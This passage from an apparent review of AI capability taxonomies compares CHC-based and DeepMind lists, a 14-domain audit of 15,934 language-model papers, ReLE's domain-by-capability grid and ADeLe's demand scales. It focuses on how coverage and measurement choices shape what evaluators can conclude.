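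If a faculty with a large gap doesn't count as covered, coverage is 60% according to the paper and 50% according to the announcement. If one test is enough, all ten faculties are probably covered. The gaps are mostly in how thoroughly faculties are tested, and even the weak areas have some tests. For example, the ten-domain list uses two benchmarks for theory of mind, which is part of social cognition.

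Burnell and colleagues want to measure speed for every faculty rather than treat it as a faculty of its own. They consider it partly cognitive, since a better strategy can save time, but it also depends on hardware and the network connection. Their approach avoids a problem with the speed domain in the ten-domain list, where a model could gain points because its developer bought faster chips. Speed still matters to users, though. For example, a self-driving car that recognizes a hazard too late isn't safe.

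Creativity isn't one of the ten faculties either, although the OECD has a separate scale for it. People commonly call an idea creative if it is new and good, but what counts as good depends on the subject and the judge. Burnell and colleagues add that these qualities may just be general features of intelligent behavior. They expect to capture parts of creativity through knowledge, problem solving and the ability to produce many different ideas.

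The taxonomy also leaves out propensities, such as a willingness to take risks. Burnell and colleagues say that decisions about releasing a system need separate tests for these. The distinction between abilities and propensities can be hard to apply to social skills. The list includes deception and persuasion, with a note that people might consider them harmful. A test of whether a system can deceive would not show whether it tends to, so that would need a separate test.

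### A crosswalk between the two lists

The definitions in the two appendices show that the lists correspond little, although both have ten entries and several of the names are similar.

| CHC-based domain | Closest DeepMind faculties | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Memory | Becomes part of a larger category |
| Reading and writing | Perception, generation | Split |
| Mathematics | Reasoning, problem solving | Split |
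| On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition | Split |
| Working memory | Executive functions, with some overlap with memory and attention | Mostly becomes part of a larger category |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning, memory | Split |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Memory, executive functions, metacognition | Split |
| Visual processing | Perception, problem solving, executive functions | Split, with image generation left over |
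| Auditory processing | Perception, generation | Split |
| Speed | None | Measured separately |

No domain in Hendrycks and colleagues' CHC-based list matches one of DeepMind's faculties exactly. The lists match best one level down, where both include deduction, planning and theory of mind. Working memory is a whole domain in the CHC-based list but only one part of executive functions in DeepMind's. The CHC-based list separates reading, vision and hearing, while DeepMind puts all three under perception and puts writing and speaking under generation. DeepMind's memory faculty combines general knowledge with much of the storage and retrieval domains.

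Attention and metacognition have no domain of their own in the CHC-based list, though some of its tests involve attention, such as finding a symbol in a text, or metacognition, such as recognizing that a question has no answer. Hendrycks and colleagues also divide social cognition among other categories, placing empathy under common sense, recognizing facial expressions under vision and theory of mind under reasoning. Nothing in their list directly tests negotiation or persuasion, so an AI system could become much more persuasive without its total score changing.

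DeepMind's list leaves out image generation, which is worth up to 3 points under visual processing in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring. Burnell and colleagues regard it as an ability people don't have, since people need tools to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference but include image generation because they consider turning ideas into images an important part of general intelligence today.

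The crosswalk can change how a system's profile looks. GPT-5 has 70% in on-the-spot reasoning, but its five parts belong to four different DeepMind faculties:

- **Reasoning:** 2 of 2 points, for deduction
- **Problem solving:** 2 of 4 points, for Raven's matrices
- **Executive functions:** 1 of 2 points, for planning and adaptation
- **Social cognition:** 2 of 2 points, for theory of mind

GPT-5's 2 points come from two written tests that don't measure how it negotiates or cooperates, so they don't show that it has perfect social cognition. Using a crosswalk to move a score to a new category doesn't add the tests that category needs.

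As with the OECD's scales, a model that stopped making up facts could get credit under different abilities. It would gain up to 4 points for retrieval in the CHC-based list, while in DeepMind's list the improvement could count as memory or metacognition.

Even where the categories match, different rules about tools can produce different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools such as internet search for their memory tests. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools and to give human participants the same tools. But they acknowledge that a system with a search engine might answer history questions without remembering any history, so they would decide test by test whether to allow tools.

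### Do human divisions fit machines?

In his work for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo expresses doubts about using CHC for AI. The main objection is that abilities that go together in people might not go together in AI systems. CHC's groups of abilities reflect whatever makes people differ, such as schooling, health and genes, while AI systems differ for other reasons, including their training data, the computing power behind them and whether they can process images.

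People can hold only a few items in working memory at once, so they have to store most of what they learn in long-term memory. A language model can keep an entire software project in its *context window*, the text it can process at one time, but GPT-5 scored 0 for storing new information between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues see long context windows as a workaround that hides this weakness. Alternatively, the division between working and long-term memory may be different in machines than in people.

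They support their view by pointing out that the workaround is expensive and doesn't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of experience. The distinction therefore reflects a real limit of such systems, whether or not the limit has the same cause as in people. Burnell and colleagues still don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because these are mechanisms of the human brain. They instead test how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long.

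The auditory domain raises a similar question. GPT-5 earned all 4 points for recognizing speech and none for telling speech sounds apart, rhythm or musical judgment, so its overall score of 60% describes none of these abilities well. This doesn't prove that the category is wrong for AI, since some people also understand speech perfectly but can't keep a beat. Researchers would need scores from many systems to find out whether these abilities belong in one category for AI, and two models are far too few.

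A list based on differences between people can also miss things that every adult does easily. Language models have had trouble counting the letters in a word because they process text in chunks instead of single letters. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "raspberry", but they give letter recognition only 1 point out of 100. Burnell and colleagues list text perception as a separate kind of perception, although people have no separate sense for text.

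The correlation between people's abilities doesn't show how balanced an AI system should be either. Fourati argues that human abilities reinforce one another, partly on the grounds that people who are good at one tend to be good at others. But that correlation could also come from a shared cause, such as good schooling, and it isn't evidence of what a machine needs. His comparison with machinery is more persuasive, since a weak component can limit a whole system. How much it matters depends on the task, though. A translation program, for example, has little use for spatial memory.

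In reply to the main objection, Hendrycks and colleagues can point out that they define AGI as matching people, so a list of human abilities is the right checklist however a machine produces its results. They don't assume that reasoning predicts other abilities in AI, and they recognize that most complex tasks use several domains at once.

This works well for the question they ask, but it doesn't solve a problem that computer scientists raised at the OECD's workshop, that passing a test reveals less about software than about a person. Until researchers find that AI systems' scores correlate as people's do, a good result on one test is weak evidence about the other tests in that category, so they have to test each ability directly.

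Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind reply that their taxonomy describes what a system can do, not how it does it. But they concede more than Hendrycks and colleagues do. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI and that AI systems have processes humans lack. Their examples of abilities that already exist in AI but not in people are generating images directly and perceiving the surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They call the taxonomy a starting point and expect later versions to include such abilities.

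If a human faculty turns out to be irrelevant to machines, it will needlessly lower coverage until somebody builds a test for it. As with the OECD's scales, an ability that people don't have can go untested without showing up as a gap. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will struggle with complex interactions. But they say researchers still need to study how strongly each of the ten faculties affects performance in real work.

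## A 14-domain taxonomy tested on 15,934 research papers

Fang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a taxonomy of AI abilities with 14 domains and 91 subskills in July 2026. They used it to sort almost 16,000 papers about language models to try to find out how much research exists on each ability.

### Fourteen domains in three layers

The team began with abilities that recur in textbooks on cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for influential theories and tests, and the team used the results to set each domain's boundaries and list its subskills. The team left out fine motor control and included feelings and motives only where these show in a model's behavior.

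Taken literally, a few of the subskills still describe humans rather than AI. Perception includes the subskill of turning physical stimuli into neural activity, which a language model can't do. Metacognition includes reflecting on one's own thinking while working with an AI partner, which describes the model's user.

The 14 domains form three layers:

- **Primitive:** perception, attention, memory
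- **Constructed:** semantic language (what words and sentences mean), pragmatic language (what people mean by them in context), reasoning, emotion, theory of mind
- **Integrative:** metacognition, social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning

Two criteria determined the layer. The first was how early the ability appears in people. Researchers can measure attention in infants, for example, while difficult planning keeps improving into early adulthood. The second was whether one ability builds on another, as moral judgment builds on understanding what someone intended. When the criteria conflicted, the second counted for more.

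Both the domains and the subskills can overlap. Working out what an ironic speaker means belongs to both pragmatic language and social reasoning, and taking another person's perspective belongs to both social reasoning and theory of mind. The taxonomy has no separate domain or subskill for mathematics, programming or general factual knowledge.

### How four models sorted the papers

Fang and colleagues collected 31,505 papers from four conferences on AI and language processing (ACL, AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2023 and 2025. They kept the 15,934 that centered on a language model and examined, explained or improved at least one ability in the taxonomy.

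Three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled every paper separately. A label was "strong" if the paper directly studied the ability, for example with a dedicated test, and "weak" if the ability only played a supporting role. The models were instructed not to assign a label based only on an engineering term that sounds psychological, such as "attention", which is also the name of a standard component of language models.

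A domain label needed support from two of the three models. This rule settled 22,922 papers. The models disagreed too much on the other 8,583 (27% of all papers screened), so Claude Opus 4.8 read each original paper and the three sets of labels, then decided. That share was probably higher among relevant papers, because the full set includes many irrelevant ones on which the models could agree that no label applied.

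Three models that agree are weaker evidence than three independent readers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies judge which of two answers was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much independent evidence as

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 judges

Labeling papers is a different task, so the figure may not carry over. Another concern is that the arbitrator comes from the same developer as one of the three labelers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes.

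### What a kappa of 0.70 can support

Two experts in cognitive science independently labeled 50 of the screened papers, including some that the models had excluded. Their agreement on domains had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose one expert says that 10 of the 50 papers directly study reasoning, and the other says 11 do. They agree that 8 papers do and 37 don't, so observed agreement is 45 out of 50, or 90%. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.78 = 66.8% of papers. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.668) ÷ 0.332 = 0.70. The 90% overstates how well they agree about reasoning, because most of it comes from papers that both experts said don't directly study it.

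McHugh, in a guide for medical researchers, regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. By that standard 0.70 passes, but with a sample of only 50, McHugh's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.95 in this example. The interval would be narrower if the published figure pools the decisions on all 14 domains, although decisions about the same paper aren't independent. In *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) calculate that distinguishing a kappa of 0.70 from one of 0.60 takes 503 cases, if half the answers are yes. Estimating it to within 0.05 takes 784.

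The 0.70 also measures agreement among the experts. Fang and colleagues don't report how well the models agreed with the experts, which is what readers most need to know to interpret the results. The check suggests that trained people can apply the domain definitions fairly consistently. It can't show whether this holds for the rare domains, since a sample of 50 would probably contain no papers on moral reasoning or creativity. The experts also didn't label subskills.

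### Coverage by domain and by subskill

The table counts only strong labels. The last column gives the commonest subskill's share of the papers in its domain.

| Domain | Subskills | Papers | Share of all papers | Commonest subskill | Share of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic language | 5 | 3,551 | 22.3% | Combining words into sentence meaning | 91.4% |
| Reasoning | 5 | 3,388 | 21.3% | Deduction | 67.7% |
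| Planning and decision-making | 14 | 2,149 | 13.5% | Comparing and choosing options | 93.0% |
| Perception | 5 | 1,954 | 12.3% | Recognizing features and patterns | 99.2% |
| Memory | 4 | 916 | 5.7% | Working memory | 69.1% |
| Attention | 3 | 722 | 4.5% | Selective attention | 99.3% |
| Pragmatic language | 7 | 560 | 3.5% | Fitting language to the context | 97.5% |
| Metacognition | 8 | 482 | 3.0% | Monitoring one's own thinking | 98.3% |
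| Social reasoning | 14 | 281 | 1.8% | Putting social information in context | 81.9% |
| Emotion | 5 | 162 | 1.0% | Recognizing emotions | 99.4% |
| Theory of mind | 6 | 114 | 0.7% | Taking another's perspective | 82.5% |
| Moral reasoning | 3 | 100 | 0.6% | Judging moral situations | 100% |
| Cultural competence | 5 | 95 | 0.6% | Applying cultural knowledge | 100% |
| Creativity | 7 | 75 | 0.5% | Coming up with ideas | 100% |

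All 14 domains are covered if one paper is enough to count, but six of them appear in fewer than 2% of papers. Fang and colleagues publish only the top three subskills in each domain, so at least 42 of the 91 subskills (46%) have some research. The other 49 could have many papers or none.

The shares can't be added up because the domains overlap. Semantic language and reasoning share 1,864 papers, more than half of each domain's total, so together they account for 32% of all papers rather than the 44% their shares sum to. At least 28% of the papers have no strong label in any domain, even though they passed the screening.

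The ranking also depends on the counting rule. Perception ranks fourth as a direct target, but it plays a supporting role in another 4,546 papers. If weak labels count, it ranks first with 6,500 papers, ahead of semantic language with 6,315.

In the median domain, the most common subskill appears in 97.9% of papers. A paper can have several subskill labels, so a high share for one subskill doesn't mean that the others are neglected. In semantic language, for example, each of the top three subskills appears in more than 84% of papers. Coverage is far more uneven in moral reasoning, where all 100 papers study moral judgment but only 20 study whether a model sticks to its stated principles under pressure, which is closer to a propensity than a capability.

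### What the total for attention hides

Attention has three subskills. Selective attention is picking out what matters and ignoring distractions, as when finding the relevant clause in a long contract. Sustained attention is staying focused for a long time, as an AI agent would need to when monitoring a company's network all night. Orienting attention is turning to something in a particular place or of a particular type, such as a warning in the corner of a screen.

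| Subskill | Papers | Share of attention papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective attention | 717 | 99.3% | 4.5% |
| Sustained attention | 158 | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| Orienting attention | 65 | 9.0% | 0.4% |

Selective attention accounts for nearly all of the 722 papers on attention. Orienting attention has fewer papers than creativity, the least-studied domain on the list, and sustained attention has about as many as emotion. If both were separate domains, they would join the six below 2%. A monitor who saw only the total would conclude that attention is reasonably well studied, because it ranks sixth out of 14 and is well above 2%.

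The gap shows up in the finer list only if the monitor also sets a minimum number of papers per subskill. All three attention subskills have at least one paper, so coverage without a minimum is still 100%. With a minimum of 2% of all papers, or 319, coverage within attention drops to one of the three subskills.

Trends in the total can also mislead. If researchers published 200 more papers on selective attention and none on the other two subskills, the domain's total would grow by 28%, but someone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised overnight would have no new evidence about whether it stays on task.

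In people, one kind of attention can poorly predict another. *Pulse Focus* (2026) validated a score based on ignoring distracting words and found no significant correlation between it and a test of sustained attention. It is unknown whether these kinds of attention are equally separate in AI systems.

### Do broad labels produce the concentration?

Only five of the 722 attention papers lack the label for selective attention, so at least 153 of the 158 papers on sustained attention also have it. Researchers may rarely study sustained attention alone, or the definition of selective attention, filtering relevant information from irrelevant, may be so broad that it fits almost any paper in the domain. "Recognizing features and patterns" has the same problem in perception. Splitting such a label into narrower ones would lower the top percentage even if the papers stayed the same.

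The rule for combining labels also pushes common subskills toward 100%. Two models had to choose a domain for it to count, but a subskill counted if just one of the models that had chosen the domain also chose the subskill. The table shows the effect on two made-up subskills, assuming that all three models chose the domain and labeled independently.

| How often each model assigns the label | Final share if one model is enough | Final share if two must agree |
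|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97% | 78% |
| 8% | 22% | 2% |

The first column of results is similar to the results for selective and sustained attention. Real models don't label independently, so the true effect is probably smaller. The rule also makes rare labels more frequent, so it can't explain why sustained attention is so far behind. The method doesn't push every domain toward 100% either, since the most common subskills of memory and reasoning stay below 70%. The gap between selective and sustained attention may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

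A similar project had trouble with both attention and broad labels. For *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had two models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 benchmark questions demands of 18 abilities. The models' ratings for one ability, attention and inhibitory control, had a correlation of at most 0.09, so the researchers dropped it. They merged the rest into eight groups, of which language applied to 100% of the questions and factual memory to 99%. A yes-or-no label that applies to every question can't distinguish between them, but the 0-to-5 ratings still let the researchers compare questions.

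### Papers are not test results

The audit measures what researchers at four conferences wrote about. A paper that introduces a test with thousands of questions counts the same as one that proposes a training method, so the number of papers on a domain doesn't show whether it has a good benchmark. Attention may lack one despite having hundreds of papers, given the gaps that Burnell and colleagues found in its tests. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that benchmarks barely measure episodic memory, the memory of particular experiences, although Fang and colleagues count 377 papers on it.

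The layers have less evidence behind them than the counts. Fang and colleagues present the dependencies between layers as hypotheses. Some pairs of domains appear together unusually often, but this shows only that people study them together. Theory of mind and social reasoning, for example, share 62 papers, about 31 times as many as their sizes would predict, which is unsurprising because their definitions overlap. Testing a dependency would require an experiment, such as training a model to improve its attention and checking whether its planning improves more than that of a similar model without the extra training.

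Paper counts also don't measure how well models perform, even on the most-studied subskill in a domain. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models a text version of the Stroop test, in which the test taker names the color of a word such as "red" and ignores its meaning. When color and word conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. The drop was much smaller in models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the largest current systems may do considerably better.

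## Grids and demand scales in place of a single list

An exam question that asks which of a patient's drugs caused a rash tests both medical knowledge and logical reasoning. If each question can have only one label, an editor has to file this one under "medicine" or "reasoning", and the record omits the other ability. With both labels, a wrong answer lowers two scores but doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or reasoned badly. Researchers have tried to solve this by crossing two lists to make a grid, and by rating every question on many scales.

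### ReLE's grid of domains and capabilities

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a grid in *ReLE* to evaluate 304 language models in Chinese. (They are not the Fudan team behind the 14-domain taxonomy.) The rows are subject domains and the columns are cognitive capabilities. A mathematics question from the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, goes in the cell for education and reasoning, and a question on medical ethics goes in the one for healthcare and knowledge. Each question belongs to exactly one cell, so the grid is a partition.

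| Domain | Knowledge retrieval | Logical reasoning | Instruction following | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and education | 5,200 | 21,450 | 3,100 | 2,406 |
| Healthcare | 18,300 | 5,100 | 4,800 | 2,048 |
| Finance | 14,200 | 8,400 | 4,100 | 2,063 |
| Law and policy | 15,100 | 6,200 | 3,500 | 887 |
| General language | 4,500 | 3,200 | 18,400 | 7,484 |
| Agents and tools | 2,100 | 15,400 | 8,033 | none |

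Of the 24 cells, 23 contain at least one question, so coverage is 96%. Coverage drops to 75% if a cell needs at least 2,500 questions to count, and to 50% if it needs at least 5,000. Open-ended legal writing has the fewest questions of any filled cell, although lawyers spend much of their time drafting documents.

An empty cell can mean that questions are missing or that the combination makes no sense. Fang, Li and colleagues say that open-ended writing rarely applies to mathematics, for example, but don't explain why the cell for agents is empty. A monitor who declared that combination meaningless would raise coverage to 100% without adding a question.

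The published figures are also inconsistent. The cells add up to 175,971 questions across six domains, but the paper reports 207,843 questions across seven. The difference of 31,872 is about the size of one row, so a domain may have been left out of the table. The paper does report scores for seven domains, including "Reasoning & Math". This puts a capability on the same list as healthcare and finance, though the grid was supposed to keep capabilities separate from such fields.

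### Telling missing knowledge from weak reasoning

A grid helps with diagnosis because a monitor can compare a low score with the others in its row and column. In this made-up example, two models do equally badly at medical reasoning.

| Cell | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, knowledge | 40% | 85% |
| Medicine, reasoning | 45% | 45% |
| Finance, knowledge | 85% | 85% |
| Finance, reasoning | 80% | 40% |

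Model A reasons well about finance but doesn't know much medicine, while Model B knows medicine but reasons badly in both subjects. Their developers would need different remedies, but couldn't work out which from the 45% alone.

The comparison assumes that the cells are about equally hard. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, point out that a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another isn't necessarily better at the second, because the questions there may be easier. If the finance questions are easier, Model A's 80% is weak evidence of how well it reasons. The reasoning cells also don't measure reasoning alone, since diagnosing a patient requires medical knowledge too.

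ReLE's results give some support for separating subjects from capabilities. Scores in the professional domains correlated at 0.54 to 0.61 with one another but at only 0.26 with scores in reasoning and language. Epoch AI's correlations between benchmark categories were much higher, though the spread of release dates may have raised them.

Fang, Li and colleagues also ranked the models under three sets of weights, which favored language, professional subjects or reasoning. A model's highest and lowest ranks differed by 11.4 places on average, compared with about 5 on two older Chinese benchmarks. The 11.4-place difference is less than 4% of the 304-place ranking, although they call it severe instability. Changes in rank matter more at the top, where Gemini 3 Pro fell from 1st to 12th.

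### How extra axes multiply the cells

ReLE's grid has no axis for language, difficulty or format. Adding these axes would make it more informative, but each one multiplies the number of cells by its number of categories. The table shows how many of the 175,971 questions each cell would hold if they were spread evenly.

| Grid | Cells | Questions per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 6 domains × 4 capabilities | 24 | 7,332 |
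| With 5 languages | 120 | 1,466 |
| With 5 levels of difficulty as well | 600 | 293 |
| With text, images and speech as well | 1,800 | 98 |

Dividing the 887 questions on legal writing among 75 cells would leave about 12 in each, too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 25% to 75% on 12 questions.

As plain lists, the same five sets of categories would have only 6 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 23 entries. Most of the extra work in a grid comes from the combinations, many of which may interest no one.

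Adaptive sampling reduces part of this cost. ReLE gives each model a small first batch of questions in every category, then asks more where its results vary most. ReLE estimates that this cut the cost of testing all 304 models from $69,000 to $20,700, while the ranking stayed close to the one from the full set of questions. Benchmark developers still have to write enough questions for every cell.

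### ADeLe's 18 demand scales

Demand scales rate each test question instead of assigning it to a cell. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how demanding each question is on 18 scales, which cover abilities, kinds of knowledge and other sources of difficulty. It calls the rated set of questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the study in *Nature*.

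| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention | Finding specific elements in a stream of information |
| Language | Verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Learning | Forming concepts and abstractions |
| Metacognition | Identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows |
| Social cognition | Modeling other minds |
| Reasoning | Logical; quantitative |
| Space | Spatial and physical reasoning |
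| Knowledge | Applied sciences (including medicine and law); natural sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

The researchers adapted the first 11 scales from Hernández-Orallo's earlier list of 14 abilities and added the other seven. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorized it. *Volume* depends on how long the task takes a competent person. Ten easy additions take longer than one and give a model more chances to make a mistake, but they don't require better arithmetic. A 19th number, *unguessability*, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

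Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. To make a 4 mean the same on every scale, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how many people could answer. If a share p of people can, a question's level is the lowest l for which

1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

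A question's level is the lowest whole number l for which a random group of 10^l people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it. The paper says "highest", but larger groups always have a better chance, so the researchers must mean the lowest. If 1% of people can answer a question, a group of 100 includes someone who can 63% of the time and a group of 1,000 almost always does, so the question is at level 3.

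### One question through the ratings

In the Sally–Anne task, a classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves it to a box. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble.

GPT-4o rates each question on one scale at a time. It receives the question and the scale's written guide, which describes each level and gives three examples of it, and answers with a whole number. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne task might get a 4 for modeling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle that asks what follows from four statements such as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might get a 4 for logic and a 0 for modeling other minds. The CHC-based list puts both kinds of question under on-the-spot reasoning.

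The Sally–Anne rating also shows a weakness in the scales. The formula implies that fewer than 1 person in 300 could answer a level 4 question, yet most schoolchildren can answer this one. The researchers treat the link to population shares as a rule of thumb that future work could calibrate. Until then, questions rated at the same level on different scales may differ greatly in difficulty.

### From ratings to an ability profile

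The battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gives 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on every question. To find a model's ability on one scale, they take the questions at each level that don't place a higher demand on any other scale, and record how often the model succeeds. They then fit an S-shaped curve to these success rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

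Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. Copying the level 5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. Artificial Analysis's category scores, by contrast, can shift when the mix of questions changes.

Profiles can also explain results that look contradictory. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in abstraction. It scored as follows on four benchmarks that supposedly all test reasoning:

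| Benchmark | Accuracy | Typical demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logic, 0 for abstraction |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Lower reasoning demands than OlymMATH Hard |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, and sometimes 5, on some scales |

The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy, although GPQA takes less reasoning. The difference probably comes from gaps in the model's scientific knowledge. A list that put all four benchmarks under "reasoning" would not show this.

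Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its questions average at least 2 on the scale for that ability, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it *specific* if it averages below 2 on every scale its creators didn't mean to test. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. The creators of MedCalcBench meant to test medical calculation, but the only scale on which it counts as sensitive is attention. Its scores therefore depend largely on whether a model can find the right details in a patient's record. The thresholds are a judgment call, and different ones would change which benchmarks fail.

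### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on the 19 numbers for each question and that model's past results. They compared it with a Llama model trained on the questions' full text and a classifier that used the average of numerical representations of their words' meanings. The table shows the chance that each method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

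| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from known tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings do no better than the trained Llama model on known tasks. They do better on new material, where a monitor most needs predictions, and their advantage is largest on new benchmarks. Training the classifier took about four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama model, although the four seconds don't include rating the questions.

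These results support the demand ratings more than the ability profiles, because the classifier doesn't use the profiles. The predictions were also weaker for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the figure fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Today's leading models are more like o1 than GPT-4o.

The *Nature* version adds comparisons with other taxonomies and other rating models, but it tests the same 15 models as the March 2025 preprint, so it contains no evidence about newer ones. Other work has mostly borrowed the approach. *Scales++* (2025), for example, uses 16 of the scales to pick small sets of questions that can replace whole benchmarks.

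Tešić and colleagues, including ADeLe co-creator Hernández-Orallo, applied a related method to a contest on cooperation between AI agents. They inferred each entry's abilities from its results and the demands of each scenario. The top entries tended to score highest where cooperation wasn't needed, a pattern that wasn't visible in the contest's overall scores. The result is encouraging for demand ratings in general, but a separate team would still need to test ADeLe's scales on current models.

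### Coverage as a region

A category on a list is either covered or not, but coverage on scales depends on which levels the questions reach and in what combinations. Suppose a monitor uses two scales, medical knowledge and logic, each with levels 0 to 5. One set of questions covers every level of medical knowledge but needs no logic, and another covers every level of logic but needs no medical knowledge. Together they cover every level of both scales but only 11 of the 36 combinations (31%). The question about the rash might need level 3 of both, which neither set tests.

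Eighteen scales with six levels each give 6¹⁸, or about 100 trillion, combinations, so 16,108 questions can cover almost none of them. Many of these combinations never occur in real tasks, so counting them all would be pointless. A monitor could instead count the combinations covered within each pair of scales. There are 153 pairs with 36 combinations each, or 5,508 in total, and each question covers 153 of them. Better still, a monitor could rate a sample of the tasks people actually give to AI and check how many have test questions with similar demands.

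ADeLe's coverage is patchy. Most of its benchmarks require no social cognition or spatial reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their social results depend on only about 300 questions. Very hard questions are also scarce, so ability scores above 5 are extrapolated. The scores also depend partly on the fitting method, which assumes that success falls to zero by level 20 and gives this assumption half the total weight.

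The researchers think predictions got worse on new benchmarks partly because those benchmarks combine demands in ways missing from the training data. They also cite the scarcity of hard questions as one explanation for the weaker predictions about the best models.

Scales are easier to extend than a grid. If someone adds a 19th scale, GPT-4o can rate the existing questions on it, which reveals any gap without a new test. To cover harder questions, Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the current levels and adding a second guide that re-rates anything now at 5+ on a range from 5 to 10+. Ratings below 5 would stay valid.

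### Who chooses the scales and who applies them

Researchers still have to decide which scales to include. Zhou and colleagues separate abilities by much the same rule as Hernández-Orallo, but they consider what tasks could conceivably require rather than what systems could master. Their rule lets them keep abilities that don't yet distinguish between models but might later. It also permits far more than 18 scales, so they had to judge which were general enough. They left out hearing and navigation because they tested only text. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, they acknowledge that all taxonomies are "culture-laden".

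Predictive accuracy alone can't determine how to divide capabilities for monitoring. The 18 scales predicted success better than two other taxonomies, including Bloom's, which ranks educational goals from remembering to evaluating. But Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted almost as well as all 18. A monitor who kept only those six would lose little accuracy today but might miss a sudden improvement in one of the other 12.

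The written guides also leave room for interpretation. Five people rated samples of 50 questions per scale, three to a question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86. But all five co-wrote the paper, and outsiders with only the written guides might agree less. The disagreement over attention in Prunty and colleagues' study, which defined the ability differently, is a reason to check each scale separately instead of relying on an average.

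The ratings also depend on which model produces them. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human ratings was 0.83, almost as high as GPT-4o's. A much smaller Llama model reached 0.74, and its ratings gave somewhat worse predictions. If a monitor switched to a new rating model every year, a benchmark's demands could appear to change just because the rating model had changed. Rating a fixed set of questions with both the old and new models would reveal such a shift.

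In the study, GPT-4o rated the demands, helped remove flawed questions, was one of two models that graded the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested. It was also the most predictable of the 15. Its ratings alone can't explain this, because the two methods that didn't use them also predicted GPT-4o best. But a question stayed in the battery only if both graders agreed on whether GPT-4o had answered it correctly, which may have removed some of the cases where its success was hardest to predict.

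## Threat categories in AI developers' safety frameworks

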